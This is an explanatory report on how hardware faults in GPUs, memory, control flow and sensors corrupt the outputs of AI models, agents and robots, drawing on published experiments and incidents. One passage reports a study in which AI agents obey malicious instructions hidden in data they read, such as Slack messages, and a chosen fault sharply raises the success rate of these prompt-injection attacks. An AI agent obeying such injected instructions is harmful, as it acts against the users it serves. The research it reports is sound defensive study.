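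The most fragile part of the last block was the down-projection, a layer that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. On yes-or-no questions, errors there reduced Phi's accuracy from 84.0% to 76.8%. A simple explanation is that the down-projection writes directly into the residual sum, and in the last block almost nothing comes after it. Huang and colleagues instead explain that compression concentrates errors while expansion dilutes them, but this is hard to reconcile with their method, which flips a bit in the layer's output, after the compression.

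### A changed number or a changed decision

An image classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. If it scores "truck" at 8.1 and "bird" at 5.0, an error has to close the gap of 3.1 to change the answer to "bird". A smaller error could change the answer for a blurred image in which the two scores are nearly equal.

In 2017, Li and colleagues studied how a wrong bit affects a model's calculation by simulating accelerators that ran four image-recognition networks. In one of their examples, a single error made a network label a truck as a bird, which might keep a self-driving car from braking in time. Only flips in high-order bits changed answers, and number formats that cover a wide range of values were more vulnerable.

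The team's later retrospective, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025), sets out four definitions of a wrong output: the top class differs from the one in the error-free run, the new top class is outside the error-free top five, the confidence in the top class changes by more than 10%, or it changes by more than 20%. The choice of definition hardly mattered for networks with 1,000 classes, because an output with a different top class usually met the other definitions too. It could matter a great deal for the warehouse robot if the program brakes only above a certain confidence.

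The retrospective also found that flips from 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits were more harmful than flips from 1 to 0, as the exponent rule predicts. It collected several teams' estimates of how often a low-level error changes an image network's output. The estimates range from about 0.1% to 1.6%, although the teams injected errors in different ways. For a network called NiN, the estimate was 1.62% in FP32 and 0.28% in FP16.

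Multiplying a fault rate by these percentages gives a rate of wrong decisions. In the invented estimate for the robot, particle strikes in the accelerator's logic caused faults at a rate of 200 FIT. If 0.28% of those faults change a decision, the rate of wrong decisions is 0.56 FIT, and if 1.62% do, it is 3.2 FIT. The choice of number format alone makes this nearly sixfold difference. A wrong decision on one image may be harmless if the robot recognises the person in the next one.

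Many studies report only the change in accuracy, which can hide how many of a model's decisions changed. If an error makes five correct answers wrong and three wrong answers correct, eight answers have changed, but the number of correct answers falls by only two. In Sun and colleagues' tests, arithmetic errors even improved one model's results considerably on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

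### Errors in generated text

Sun and colleagues tested three general-purpose language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, along with several related and specialised ones. One random fault per run lowered performance by an average of 2.28% relative to error-free runs. The loss was 1.65% on multiple-choice questions and 3.2% on tasks where the model had to write an answer. The largest loss, 13.09%, occurred when Qwen2.5-7B solved school mathematics problems with two flipped bits in one of its weights.

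In the multiple-choice tests, the model scores the given options once, and a small disturbance often leaves their order unchanged. When a model writes, it produces one token at a time, and each token, right or wrong, becomes part of the input for every later one. In one example from the study, a plus sign became a minus sign in the second step of a calculation, and the following steps carried the mistake through to the final answer.

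Huang and colleagues found that models recovered less often from errors in the first few tokens than from later ones. They also took one mathematics problem and injected 100 errors at every fourth token. At most positions the model still gave the right answer almost every time, but at two positions accuracy fell by up to 10%. The researchers suggest that the reasoning depends on the tokens at these two positions, as it would on a number in a calculation but not on a word such as "the".

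Some corrupted outputs are obviously wrong because they consist of repeated or meaningless tokens. On the mathematics problems, Sun and colleagues found that such outputs made up 13.28% of the total after weight errors and about 1% after arithmetic errors. Flips in the fraction bits never caused them. Two random flips in a 16-bit weight include the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time, so this bit alone could account for most of these outputs.

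Most of the other wrong answers read normally, which makes them harder to catch. The study compares each answer with the reference solution rather than with the model's answer from a fault-free run, so some of these may be mistakes the model would have made anyway.

Sun and colleagues conclude that memory errors are more harmful than arithmetic errors, but Huang and colleagues found the reverse when the fault struck while the model was computing its first output token. Arithmetic errors then reduced Phi's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 79.4%, while memory errors in the weights reduced it only to 83.1%. At that stage the model processes a single row, and an arithmetic error in this row directly affects the answer. While the model was reading the prompt, when an arithmetic error usually hits a less important token, weight errors again did more harm, so the two studies are compatible.

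ECC also limits when the results of the weight experiments apply. Sun and colleagues flip two bits because ECC cannot repair two, but standard ECC does detect them, and the system then normally stops the work. Their results describe what happens if the model uses a wrong weight, which is possible if the hardware has no ECC or if an earlier circuit wrote the wrong value. Chen, Tan and colleagues point out in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* that cheap or outdated hardware often lacks error correction, so such errors are a greater concern there than in a modern data centre.

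#### Chances to recover

Longer text gives an error more time to spread, but it also gives the model more chances to correct itself. Sun and colleagues compared models that wrote out their reasoning (chain of thought) with the same models giving only a final number. Chain of thought made the answers more robust: arithmetic errors hardly affected them, and performance after weight errors stayed at around 90% of normal, which was still better than for direct answers. The arithmetic comparison favours chain of thought because the researchers injected those errors only into the reasoning, not the final answer. The weight errors lasted for the whole run, so they are the fairer test. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026), which reanalyses published results, also lists chain of thought as more robust to hardware faults than direct answers on the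 same questions.

How the program selects tokens also affects how well a model withstands errors. A program normally takes the most likely token at each step. With beam search, it keeps several candidate texts and can drop one that an error has made unlikely. Sun and colleagues found that beam search helped two specialised models withstand arithmetic errors, and that keeping two candidates gave most of the benefit.

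An *agent*, a language model that uses software tools over several steps, can also see the results of its own mistakes. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, ran agents with two flipped bits in one random weight. In runs with an invalid tool call, the agents still completed the task 3.3% to 25.9% of the time, depending on the model. Some noticed that nothing had changed and tried again, while others checked the tool's required format and corrected the call. The rate of invalid calls reached 61.4% for one model, but the study gives no rate for runs without flipped bits, so the fault may not have caused all of them.

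The agents never recovered from what Rubey and colleagues call a token storm, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. Token storms occurred in 11.3% of runs with Qwen3.6-27B, again close to the one-in-eight chance of hitting the top exponent bit. They occurred in only 1.3% and 4.8% of runs with two other models, so a flip in that bit does not always ruin the output. In a smart-home test, faults reduced Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 75.6% to 71.4% but increased its average output length by 51%. Token storms accounted for almost all of the extra text across the three benchmarks.

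Other runs contained actions with the correct format but the wrong content, such as an incorrect number or an unjustified change to a payment. A program that checks only whether a command is valid would carry these out.

### Experts, cached attention and smaller number formats

A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. A wrong weight in an expert that the router doesn't select has no effect. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found a mixture model from Microsoft's Phi family more robust to weight errors than the ordinary Phi model. On the science questions, weight errors while the models read the prompt lowered the mixture model's score by 0.7 percentage points and the ordinary model's by 1.4.

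Sun and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where their mixture model was slightly more vulnerable than a comparable ordinary one. They explain that a faulty expert may directly affect about a quarter of the prompt's tokens. The error then spreads to other tokens and changes which experts the routers in later blocks select, which lowers accuracy further. On translation and question answering, the mixture model was more robust. Each study compared only one mixture model with one ordinary model, and from different families, so the question remains open.

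Both teams agree that the router is sensitive. When Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in router weights during translation, the selection of experts changed in 78.6% of cases. At least one output token changed in 47.4% of those cases, so about 37% of the errors altered the text. Average translation quality fell by only around 2%, partly because a translation with one different word can still be good. The router holds less than 0.1% of the model's weights, so a random fault rarely hits it.

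While writing, a language model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory so it doesn't have to recompute them. This *KV cache* grows with the text. A wrong entry stays in the cache for the rest of the answer, and the model may read it for each new token, but unlike a wrong weight, it belongs to only one token in one conversation. Huang and colleagues found that flips in the cache reduced accuracy on the science questions by only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. However, the effect varied sharply between layers, and they don't know why. In Phi, accuracy was 82.5% with errors in layer 8 and 73.3% with errors in layer 9.

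*Quantised* models store their weights as small integers to save memory. Sun and colleagues compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B with the BF16 original, and both quantised versions kept nearly 100% of their performance after two bit flips in a weight. This is consistent with the fact that a bit flip can change a small integer only by a limited amount. Quantisation slightly reduced accuracy even without faults. Among the floating-point formats, both teams found FP16 the most robust and BF16 the least, with FP32 in between.

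These rankings describe what happens after a bit flips, not how often a circuit makes errors in each format. Four of the defective ByteDance GPUs miscalculated in FP32 or FP64 but not in BF16, so a designer should also consider which circuits will do the arithmetic.

### Are neural networks naturally fault-tolerant?

According to Li and colleagues' retrospective, researchers before 2017 generally believed that neural networks could absorb soft errors because the networks tolerate small disturbances. This is true of most random single flips. A model will usually mask a flip in a fraction bit, an exponent flip that shrinks a weight, an error that is multiplied by a zero activation, or a small change to a score that is well ahead of the others. Li and colleagues call image networks "naturally highly resilient" based on the estimates they collected, but maintain that a single error can still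 cause a safety violation.

Both statements can be true because the average loss can be small even when the worst case is severe. Huang and colleagues measured how flipping each bit position in Phi's FP16 arithmetic, while the model read the prompt, affected its accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Flipping the top exponent bit reduced accuracy from 84.0% to 62.8%, a loss of 21.2 percentage points. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so it would contribute about 1.3 points to the average loss. The measured average over random flips in the same setting was also 1.3 points, so this one bit position could account for nearly all of the damage.

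The number of dangerous bits can be very large even when their share is small. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits. If 0.1% of those bits could each change an important decision when flipped, the model would have 112 million dangerous bits.

Averages over single random flips are a particularly poor guide to the effects of a defective chip. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU. One simulated fault in a Tensor Core corrupted patches of nine neighbouring values at the same bit position, and another in the L1 cache corrupted an entire row of a matrix. A permanent fault also repeats. If a model masks 99.7% of errors and a faulty multiplier makes one error per image, the chance that at least one of 1,000 images leads to a wrong decision is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that the errors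 are independent, but they may not be, because the same fault can strike the same place every time, whether or not the model is sensitive to errors there.

An average over many faults can hide a single fault that makes an agent easier to attack. Rubey and colleagues tested whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, such as a message in a chat channel. Averaged over many random faults, the success rate of these attacks changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. The researchers then took one random fault that had caused an agent to obey such an instruction and repeated the whole test with that fault in place. The attacks succeeded in 43% of cases instead of 31%, and in the tests that used the workplace chat program Slack, the rate rose from 57% to 92%. Because the researchers selected this fault for its bad effect, the result does not show how common such faults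 are. The agent completed 58% of its ordinary tasks with the fault and 56% without it, so a test of task performance alone would not have revealed the problem.

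## Tracing faults in control flow, addressing and timing

A model can fail even if every multiplication it performs is correct. A hardware fault may make the processor run the wrong instructions, read or write data in the wrong place, or deliver a result too late for a robot to use.

### How a processor loses its place

Control flow is the order in which a processor executes instructions. The processor tracks it with a register called the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. The counter normally advances one instruction at a time, but a branch can set it to a different address, depending on a condition such as whether a loop has finished.

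Suppose the robot's program adds up 4,096 products, using a loop counter i that runs from 0 to 4,095. If a bit flip changes i from 100 to 1,124, the program skips 1,024 products. If the same bit flips the other way, from 1,124 to 100, the program adds 1,024 products twice. If i jumps from 100 to 8,292, the outcome depends on the loop's exit test. A loop that runs while i is less than 4,096 stops at once and leaves out 3,996 products. A loop that runs until i equals 4,096 keeps reading past the end of the array, probably until it reaches memory it isn't allowed to read.

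A bit flip in an instruction may turn an addition into a subtraction, or into a code the processor doesn't recognise, which stops the program. A flip in the program counter can skip a layer, run it twice, or send the processor into memory that holds no instructions. A wrong branch condition is harder to notice, because the program then follows a path the programmer wrote. The robot might detect a person and still take the branch for an empty aisle.

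### One scheduler fault, many wrong results

A GPU program runs as thousands of *threads*, each computing a small part of the output. Nvidia's GPUs group threads into *warps* of 32, which run the same instructions on different data. Each thread's index number determines which data it processes, and a scheduler selects which warp runs next.

If each thread computes one output, a wrong multiplication corrupts one value. But if the scheduler gives a warp the index numbers of another warp, its 32 threads repeat the other warp's work, and their own 32 outputs are never computed. A fault that drops a whole block of warps can remove hundreds of outputs.

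Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU, reduced to two multiprocessors. When a fault in the control logic silently corrupted the results, it often affected 20% to 75% of a multiprocessor's output. Faults in the arithmetic units typically affected less of the output, but these units take up most of the chip's area and so contain more of the possible faults.

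About half of the corrupted values were zeros. The researchers explain that control faults often cancel a calculation, so the output memory keeps the zeros it started with. If the robot's program reuses the same output memory for every image, a cancelled calculation would leave the number from the previous image, which looks much more plausible than a zero.

*Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management* (Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues, 2023) examines how such faults in the scheduler and in the units that fetch and decode instructions affect complete programs. The researchers simulated the faults, sorted the resulting errors into 13 types and reproduced 11 of them in 15 programs on a real GPU. Wrong instructions, registers and constants mostly caused crashes, at average rates of 87% to 95% depending on the type. A permanent fault corrupts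 many instructions, so at least one is likely to perform an illegal operation.

Errors in managing the threads were more often silent. Wrongly switching individual threads on or off caused a silent error in 61% of cases, wrongly switching whole warps on or off in 54%, and corrupting branch conditions in 38%. Errors that misdirected a whole block of threads caused more crashes (57%) than silent errors (34%).

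Two of the programs were image-recognition networks, and for most error types, nearly every error affected their output. This suggests that a network's tolerance of small numerical errors offers little protection when the GPU skips part of the work. But the simulated circuits follow an old Nvidia design, so the mix of error types may differ on a current chip.

### The right value in the wrong place

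To find weight number i in memory, the processor calculates

address = base + i × size

where base is the start of the array and size is the number of bytes per weight. A flip in one thread's i fetches one wrong weight, but a flip in a shared base address affects every thread that uses it. If the base moves by 64 bytes, each thread reads a 16-bit weight 32 places away from the one it needs. These are all ordinary weights, so a check for abnormally large numbers probably won't find anything wrong.

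A wrong address does more damage when the program writes to it, because the intended location keeps its old content and the program overwrites something else. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced such a case in a language model. A bit flipped in a register used to calculate an address, and the GPU stored a correct result in the wrong place.

One study tested six small language models on an Nvidia A100 by flipping bits in the registers that instructions read. A single flip crashed the program or changed at least one output token in 21.7% of runs. Over 90% of the crashes came from identifiable illegal operations, mostly involving memory addresses or registers outside the allowed range. Of 200 silent errors, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses.

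The type of instruction therefore roughly indicates the outcome. Faults in integer instructions mainly caused crashes, because GPU programs use these instructions to calculate addresses, while faults in floating-point instructions caused 59% of the silent errors. The bit position mattered much more for silent errors than for crashes. Flips in the lower bits caused crashes about 17% of the time and silent errors less than 1% of the time. When the top exponent bit flipped, the rate of silent errors reached about 24% in some models.

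Error correction (ECC) also changes the balance between silent errors and crashes. Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs*, exposed two generations of Nvidia GPUs to a neutron beam. Without ECC, silent errors were on average 1.2 times as frequent as crashes and hangs on the older generation and 4.1 times as frequent on the newer one. With ECC, crashes and hangs were 2.2 and 2.7 times as frequent as silent errors, respectively. ECC prevented many silent errors and up to 98% of the crashes from illegal addresses, but it also stopped programs when it found errors it couldn't correct. The test exaggerated this effect on the newer GPUs because their main memory was also in the beam.

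#### What memory protection misses

The memory management unit stops a program that uses an address outside the memory it is allowed to use. It doesn't detect a wrong address inside that memory, so the share of wrong addresses it catches depends on where they point.

In *BitIR*, Dunlavy, Papka and Lan (2026) flipped the same bits in eight programs on GPUs from Nvidia, Intel and AMD. One program rotates a matrix, which mostly means moving numbers. When they corrupted its addresses, 79.1% of the faults caused a visible failure on the Nvidia GPU. About 94% of the faults on the Intel GPU and about 95% on the AMD GPU silently produced wrong output, often because the wrong address was still valid.

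This doesn't show that Nvidia's GPUs are generally better at exposing faults. In the study's one machine-learning program, 81.5% of faults caused a visible failure on the AMD GPU, compared with less than 1% on the other two. Across all eight programs, only 10.4% of the faults had the same outcome on all three GPUs. The compilers and system software also differed, so the chips themselves may not explain the differences. The robot's designer can therefore learn little from a test on one make of GPU about how the same program will fail on another.

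A *bounds check* is stricter than memory protection. Before using an index, the program checks that it lies within the array, which also catches an index that would reach into another of the program's own arrays. A wrong index that still lies within the array passes the check.

### Two crashes at ByteDance

The defective GPUs at ByteDance caused two crashes during the training of mixture-of-experts models, in which a router assigns each token to an expert. The crashes show how far an error can travel before a check stops it. Zheng and colleagues illustrate each crash with a few lines of code.

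In the first example, the router assigns four tokens to experts 0, 1, 0 and 1.

1. The program counts the tokens for each expert and makes a plan: two for expert 0 and two for expert 1.
2. It creates a table of zeros with one row per token and one column per expert.
3. A *scatter* operation should write a 1 in each row, in the column of the chosen expert. The defective GPU corrupted this step.
4. The program later tries to split the tokens according to the plan. The sizes don't match, and it stops with a shape mismatch error.

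For example, if the scatter left the third row empty, the program might collect only three tokens and then try to split them into two groups of two. Zheng and colleagues place the corruption in the token count rather than the scatter. With either error, the plan would no longer match the data.

The second crash began with a *modulo* operation, which keeps the remainder after a division.

1. The program divides each token's number by the vocabulary size and keeps the remainder, which should always be smaller than the vocabulary size. The defective GPU returned a wrong result.
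2. The program adds an offset to select the right section of a table that holds one row of numbers per token.
3. It keeps only the positions it needs.
4. It looks up the rows. At least one index pointed outside the table, so the program crashed with a segmentation fault, the operating system's response to an illegal memory access.

With a vocabulary of 1,000 and an offset of 5,000, token number 2,345 should give a remainder of 345 and therefore row 5,345. If the GPU returned a remainder of 900,345, the program would try to read row 905,345, which doesn't exist.

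Both error messages pointed to the last step, where the code was correct. The split failed because it received mismatched sizes, and the lookup failed because it received an impossible index. The operation that produced the wrong value had already finished without an error. Engineers looked for a software bug at the last step because an error message shows where the program stopped. GPU programs can make the search harder, because the main processor often queues several operations at once and may not report a failure until a later line.

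With slightly different errors, both programs could have continued. Suppose the scatter put the third token's 1 in the column for expert 1. The program would still collect four tokens. If it then grouped them by expert and split them two and two, tokens 2 and 3 would each go to the wrong expert. Similarly, if the modulo operation returned 346 instead of 345, the lookup would return the row for a different token. The shape and memory checks would accept these wrong values because they are possible.

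### Late, stale and missing results

Some faults corrupt no numbers but still make the robot act wrongly. An accelerator can hang and never return a result if a fault creates an endless loop, or if threads wait for one that the scheduler has dropped. A slow accelerator may return a correct result after the deadline. One of ByteDance's defective GPUs took 50 times as long as normal for some calculations, although its results were also wrong.

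Suppose the warehouse robot runs a 10 Hz control loop, taking an image and updating its motor command every 100 milliseconds (ms). Each command normally reaches the motors 80 ms after the image. The robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and needs 75 cm to stop once it brakes. A person steps into its path just after the image at 0 ms, so the image at 100 ms is the first to show them.

| What happens to the image taken at 100 ms | Braking starts at | Total stopping distance |
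|---|---|---|
| The robot processes it on time | 180 ms | 1.02 m |
| Processing takes 40 ms longer than normal | 220 ms | 1.08 m |
| The program reuses the previous output once | 280 ms | 1.17 m |
| The accelerator hangs, and the robot brakes 300 ms after the last command | 380 ms | 1.32 m |
| The program keeps reusing the previous output | never | none |

If a single image is missed, the machine moves 15 cm without a new one, which may be harmless if the designer has left enough room. An output that stays frozen is far more dangerous, because the motors still receive well-formed commands on time.

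How often faults cause hangs also depends on the platform. In Dunlavy and colleagues' tests, 7.1% of faults caused a hang on the Intel GPU, compared with 0.5% on Nvidia's and 0.2% on AMD's. In the neutron tests on the older GPUs, the image-recognition network YOLOv3 crashed or hung about five times as often as it gave a silent wrong output, even without ECC. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute this to the many operations that the main processor must start on the GPU and the large amounts of data the two exchange.

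### Checking order and time

A *watchdog timer* counts down and triggers a stop or restart unless the program resets it in time. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used two in their tests. A software watchdog restarted the program when it stopped responding, and a networked power switch restarted the whole computer when the computer stopped responding. The power switch was necessary because a software watchdog can't act if the operating system has hung.

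A watchdog timer shows only that something is still resetting it. If the robot's main processor resets the timer on every cycle, it may keep resetting it while the accelerator hangs and the program reuses an old output. The program should reset the timer only after receiving a new result. The watchdog also needs its own clock, because a shared clock that runs slow will delay both the program and the alarm.

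A *deadline monitor* checks the age of each result. If it makes the robot brake whenever a command hasn't arrived within 100 ms of the image it is based on, braking in the example starts at 200 ms instead of 380 ms after a hang, so the robot travels 27 cm less before braking. The monitor doesn't detect a wrong command that arrives on time, and it can miss an old output if the program gives it a new timestamp.

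*Sequence numbers* help detect stale results. The camera numbers each image, and the program sends that number to the motor controller with the command. The controller can then reject commands with repeated or out-of-order numbers and detect gaps in the sequence. Steimers and Schneider list repeated, reordered, lost and delayed messages among the faults to consider when an AI system depends on a network. But if a GPU skips its calculation and the program attaches the new number to the old output, the check passes. Filling the output memory with an invalid value before processing each image would expose many such cases.

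*Control-flow signatures* check whether the parts of a program run in an allowed order. Suppose the robot's program has three blocks: "read image" (0101), "run model" (0011) and "send command" (1001). At each transition, the program updates a running signature with the exclusive-or operation (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The update for entering "run model" is 0110, the XOR of the first two block numbers:

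0101 XOR 0110 = 0011

The result matches the number for "run model", so the program continues. The update for entering "send command" is 1010, the XOR of the second and third block numbers. If a fault makes the program jump there directly from "read image", the calculation is

0101 XOR 1010 = 1111

This does not match 1001, so the program detects the jump.

A basic signature doesn't detect a branch that takes the wrong path if both paths are allowed, or a loop that ends too early. On a GPU, a thread that never starts never runs its check. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues suggest combining control-flow checks with duplicate threads against scheduler faults, but they did not test this. For the units that fetch and decode instructions, they consider software protection infeasible because a fault there affects every thread.

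Even when a check detects a fault, the robot may not recover in time. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose GPU must process 40 images per second, which leaves 25 ms for each. Restarting a computer takes far longer than that, so the car needs another way to stay safe while its GPU is unavailable.

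## Tracing faults in sensors and output signals

Making the GPU's arithmetic more reliable doesn't stop a camera from sending the model a wrong image, or a correct brake command from changing on its way to the motors.

### One frame from light to tensor

An image sensor is a chip with a grid of cells, one per pixel, that turn light into electric charge. A defective cell gives the same reading in any light and shows up as a *dead pixel*, a dot that stays dark or bright.

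In the CMOS sensors that most cameras use, transistors next to each cell turn the charge into a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a number. Many of these chips have one converter per column, so a faulty converter leaves a vertical stripe. Electrical noise can add faint parallel lines across the image, called *banding*. The converter measures each voltage against a reference, and a fault that lowers this reference is one cause of *wrong gain*. If the reference falls by 20%, every reading rises by 25%, and bright areas such as a white wall reach the maximum and lose all detail.

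The numbers then go to the image processor. Each cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, so the image processor estimates the other two from neighbouring cells (*demosaicing*). It also balances the colours, reduces noise and corrects lens flaws. A flipped bit in one of the processor's settings affects every frame until something rewrites the setting. If the flip raises the gain for red, the whole warehouse looks reddish.

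The camera sends each frame over a cable, line by line, and a loose connector can lose some of these lines. One receiver may leave the missing lines black, while another keeps the same lines from an older frame or closes the gap, which moves everything below it upwards. Losing a single byte can also swap the colour channels. If each pixel takes three bytes in the order red, green, blue, every byte after the lost one moves up one place, and the program reads green as red and blue as green.

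At the other end, a controller writes the frame into memory. If the controller stops, the program reads the old frame again, a fault called a *frozen frame*. If it stops halfway through a frame, the top half is new and the bottom half is old. Finally, the program arranges the pixels into the model's input tensor and records when the camera took the picture. A wrong address here can shift the image or mix up its colours.

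A wrong timestamp doesn't alter a camera image, but it can make a robot misplace the objects in it. If a robot is turning at 90° per second and the timestamp is off by 100 milliseconds, the robot's estimate of its heading when the image was taken will be off by 9°. It will then place a person 4 metres away about 63 cm from their actual position.

### Lidar, radar and inertial sensors

A lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses, so a timing error of one nanosecond changes the result by 15 cm. According to Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, an ageing laser shortens the lidar's range, a noisy detector adds points where there is nothing, and worn timing circuits drop or freeze frames.

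The typical hardware faults in radar are a weakening amplifier and dead antenna elements. If a fraction f of the elements fails, the antenna's gain changes by 20 log₁₀(1 − f) decibels, so losing a quarter of them lowers the gain by 2.5 decibels. The failed elements also make the radar less accurate at measuring direction.

Inertial sensors measure the robot's acceleration and rotation. The program adds up their readings over time, so a small constant error accumulates. A gyroscope that is wrong by half a degree per second puts the heading off by 30° after one minute if nothing corrects it.

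### Bad images from healthy electronics

Mud on the lens, fog and low sun also spoil images, even though the electronics are working correctly. Possenti and colleagues point out that the safety standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but cannot cope with the conditions. Adversarial images are a third case, in which the camera accurately records a pattern that somebody designed to mislead the model.

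The model receives only numbers, so it may respond to different faults in the same way. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) treats a broken vibration damper and a badly focused lens as one fault in its tests because both blur the image. It also combines dust on the sensor chip with dirt on the lens.

The engineer still needs to know the cause, because cleaning the lens won't repair a faulty converter. Electronic faults often follow the rows and columns of the chip, and many remain visible when someone covers the lens. Position is a weaker clue, because dirt and dead pixels both stay in the same place while the scene moves.

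Tests of random faults are also a poor guide to how a system will handle deliberate attacks. Ceccarelli and Secci found that their detectors tolerated hundreds of random dead pixels, but they note that an attacker can change a classifier's answer by altering a few well-chosen pixels.

### Why a frozen frame is harder to catch than a missing one

When a frame is missing, the program waits for data that never comes, and a deadline monitor can flag the delay. A frozen frame arrives on time, in the right format and with normal brightness, and the model detects the same objects in it with the same confidence as before.

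A frozen image can have worse consequences than no image. If the picture freezes while a robot is driving towards a person, the person appears to stay at the same distance. A program that estimates speed from successive frames then calculates that the person is moving away at the robot's own speed.

A shifted image is also plausible, because a shelf moved by 20 pixels still looks like a shelf. Possenti and colleagues are especially concerned about slow drift in a sensor's alignment, because the system keeps operating while its sensors' readings gradually diverge.

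The paper comes with a free toolkit of 94 routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. One routine delays camera frames by up to 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. The published examples show the faulty data but not how a driving model responds to them.

### Experiments with faulty cameras

Ceccarelli and Secci listed the ways each component of a camera could fail and simulated the failures in 130 settings. They applied every setting to 480 or 500 street images and ran six car detectors on the results. They scored the detectors by average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the cars and gives fewer false alarms. The results for one detector, ResNet50, show how much the type of fault matters.

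| Simulated fault | Average precision of ResNet50 |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| 500 dead pixels | 84% |
| Banding, worse of two patterns | 84% |
| Dirt on the lens, worst of 36 patterns | 78% |
| Rain on the lens, worst of 5 patterns | 21% |
| Image processor does not correct colour fringes, four settings | 7% to 56% |
| Colour filter fails | below 10% |

Faults that changed the whole image did far more harm than faults in single cells, which did little. The colour-filter result needs some caution. According to the study, the test multiplied the red, green and blue values by about 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11. If it did not then add the three products to make a grey image, the image would have been dark and greenish, and the detectors might have failed for lack of brightness rather than colour.

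Two of the detectors used a pair of cameras to judge distance, and the researchers injected faults into only one camera. The other camera often could not compensate, because the distance calculation needs both images. With the mildest uncorrected colour fringes, the detector Disp R-CNN still scored 80% at finding cars in the image, but its score for locating them in three dimensions fell from 58% to 2%. Testing only whether the system still recognised cars would miss most of this damage.

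The same researchers then tested a simulated car that steered by a single camera. They ran 150 drives without faults and 150 with each of 17 faults, about 80 hours of driving in total. The car collided 4 times without faults, 5 times with one dead pixel and 6 times with banding. Heavy blur, strong noise, condensation and a broken lens were among the worst faults. Most collisions happened in turns.

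Some drives succeeded even when the image was completely black, because the car went straight ahead and nothing was in its way. The share of completed drives can therefore make a car that receives no visual information look partly fault-tolerant.

#### Does a second kind of sensor help?

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tian, Ding and colleagues tested Baidu's Apollo driving software, which combines cameras with lidar. They simulated 100 traffic scenarios for each fault and repeated the test ten times. They counted a violation only if the car collided, obstructed others, broke a traffic rule or failed to arrive, and if it drove the same scenario safely without the fault.

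Apollo coped well with some camera faults. A tilted camera caused an average of 0.6 violations per 100 scenarios, while a tilted lidar caused 95. Failing laser beams in the lidar caused 61 and electromagnetic interference 87. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies mainly on the lidar for positions and distances, so the lidar can compensate for a misplaced camera but not the other way round.

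Wrong colour gain caused 9.4 violations. A reddish tint made the software read a green traffic light as red, so the car stopped and blocked traffic. A yellowish tint made the software read a yellow light as green. The lidar could not correct either mistake because it does not detect the colour of the light.

The researchers also tried to reproduce some of the simulated violations with a real vehicle, using cardboard boxes as the other road users. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a strong flashlight at both sensors at once. About 60% of the selected violations recurred with the camera faults, about 80% with the lidar faults and 92% with the flashlight. This is good evidence that the simulation resembles reality for optical and mechanical faults, but weaker evidence for electronic faults, because the team avoided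 tests that might damage the sensors.

A failure rate cannot be calculated from either experiment. Tian and colleagues used a search program to find the most harmful settings of each fault, so their figure of 95 violations per 100 scenarios does not measure how often a randomly tilted lidar is dangerous. Ceccarelli and Secci found no reliable data on how often each camera failure occurs. Neither study tested frozen or late frames.

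### A correct decision and a wrong command

Suppose the warehouse robot has stopped to let a person pass. The program sends the motor controller a speed of 0, stored as a 16-bit whole number in millimetres per second. If a bit flips in a register or in the message, the new speed depends on which bit it was. Flipping the bit worth 1,024 moves the robot forward at about 1 metre per second, and flipping the bit worth 128 moves it at about 13 cm per second. The model's decision was correct in both cases, so the fault would not appear in a log of its decisions.

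Faults can also occur after the message has arrived. A transistor in the motor's power circuit may get stuck on, or a worn brake may not grip. The controller can detect many such faults by comparing the commanded speed with a wheel sensor's reading. This check fails if the wheel sensor is wrong too, or if the wheels are locked and the robot is sliding.

A flipped bit in a message usually affects only one command. A flip in a stored setting, such as the number that converts speed into motor voltage, persists like a flip in a stored weight and affects every later command.

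### Two aircraft with conventional software

Two aviation incidents show how wrong data can get past several layers of protection. Neither aircraft used an AI model for flight control.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, twice pitched nose-down off the coast of Western Australia, injuring more than a hundred people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found in its final report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), that one of the aircraft's three air-data units had begun to send false spikes in several measurements without marking them as invalid, including the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another.

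The flight-control computers filtered out such spikes by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds after detecting one. But if another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as real. They then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not about to stall. The investigators could not identify what had triggered the fault in the air-data unit, and they did not have enough evidence to confirm or rule out a particle strike.

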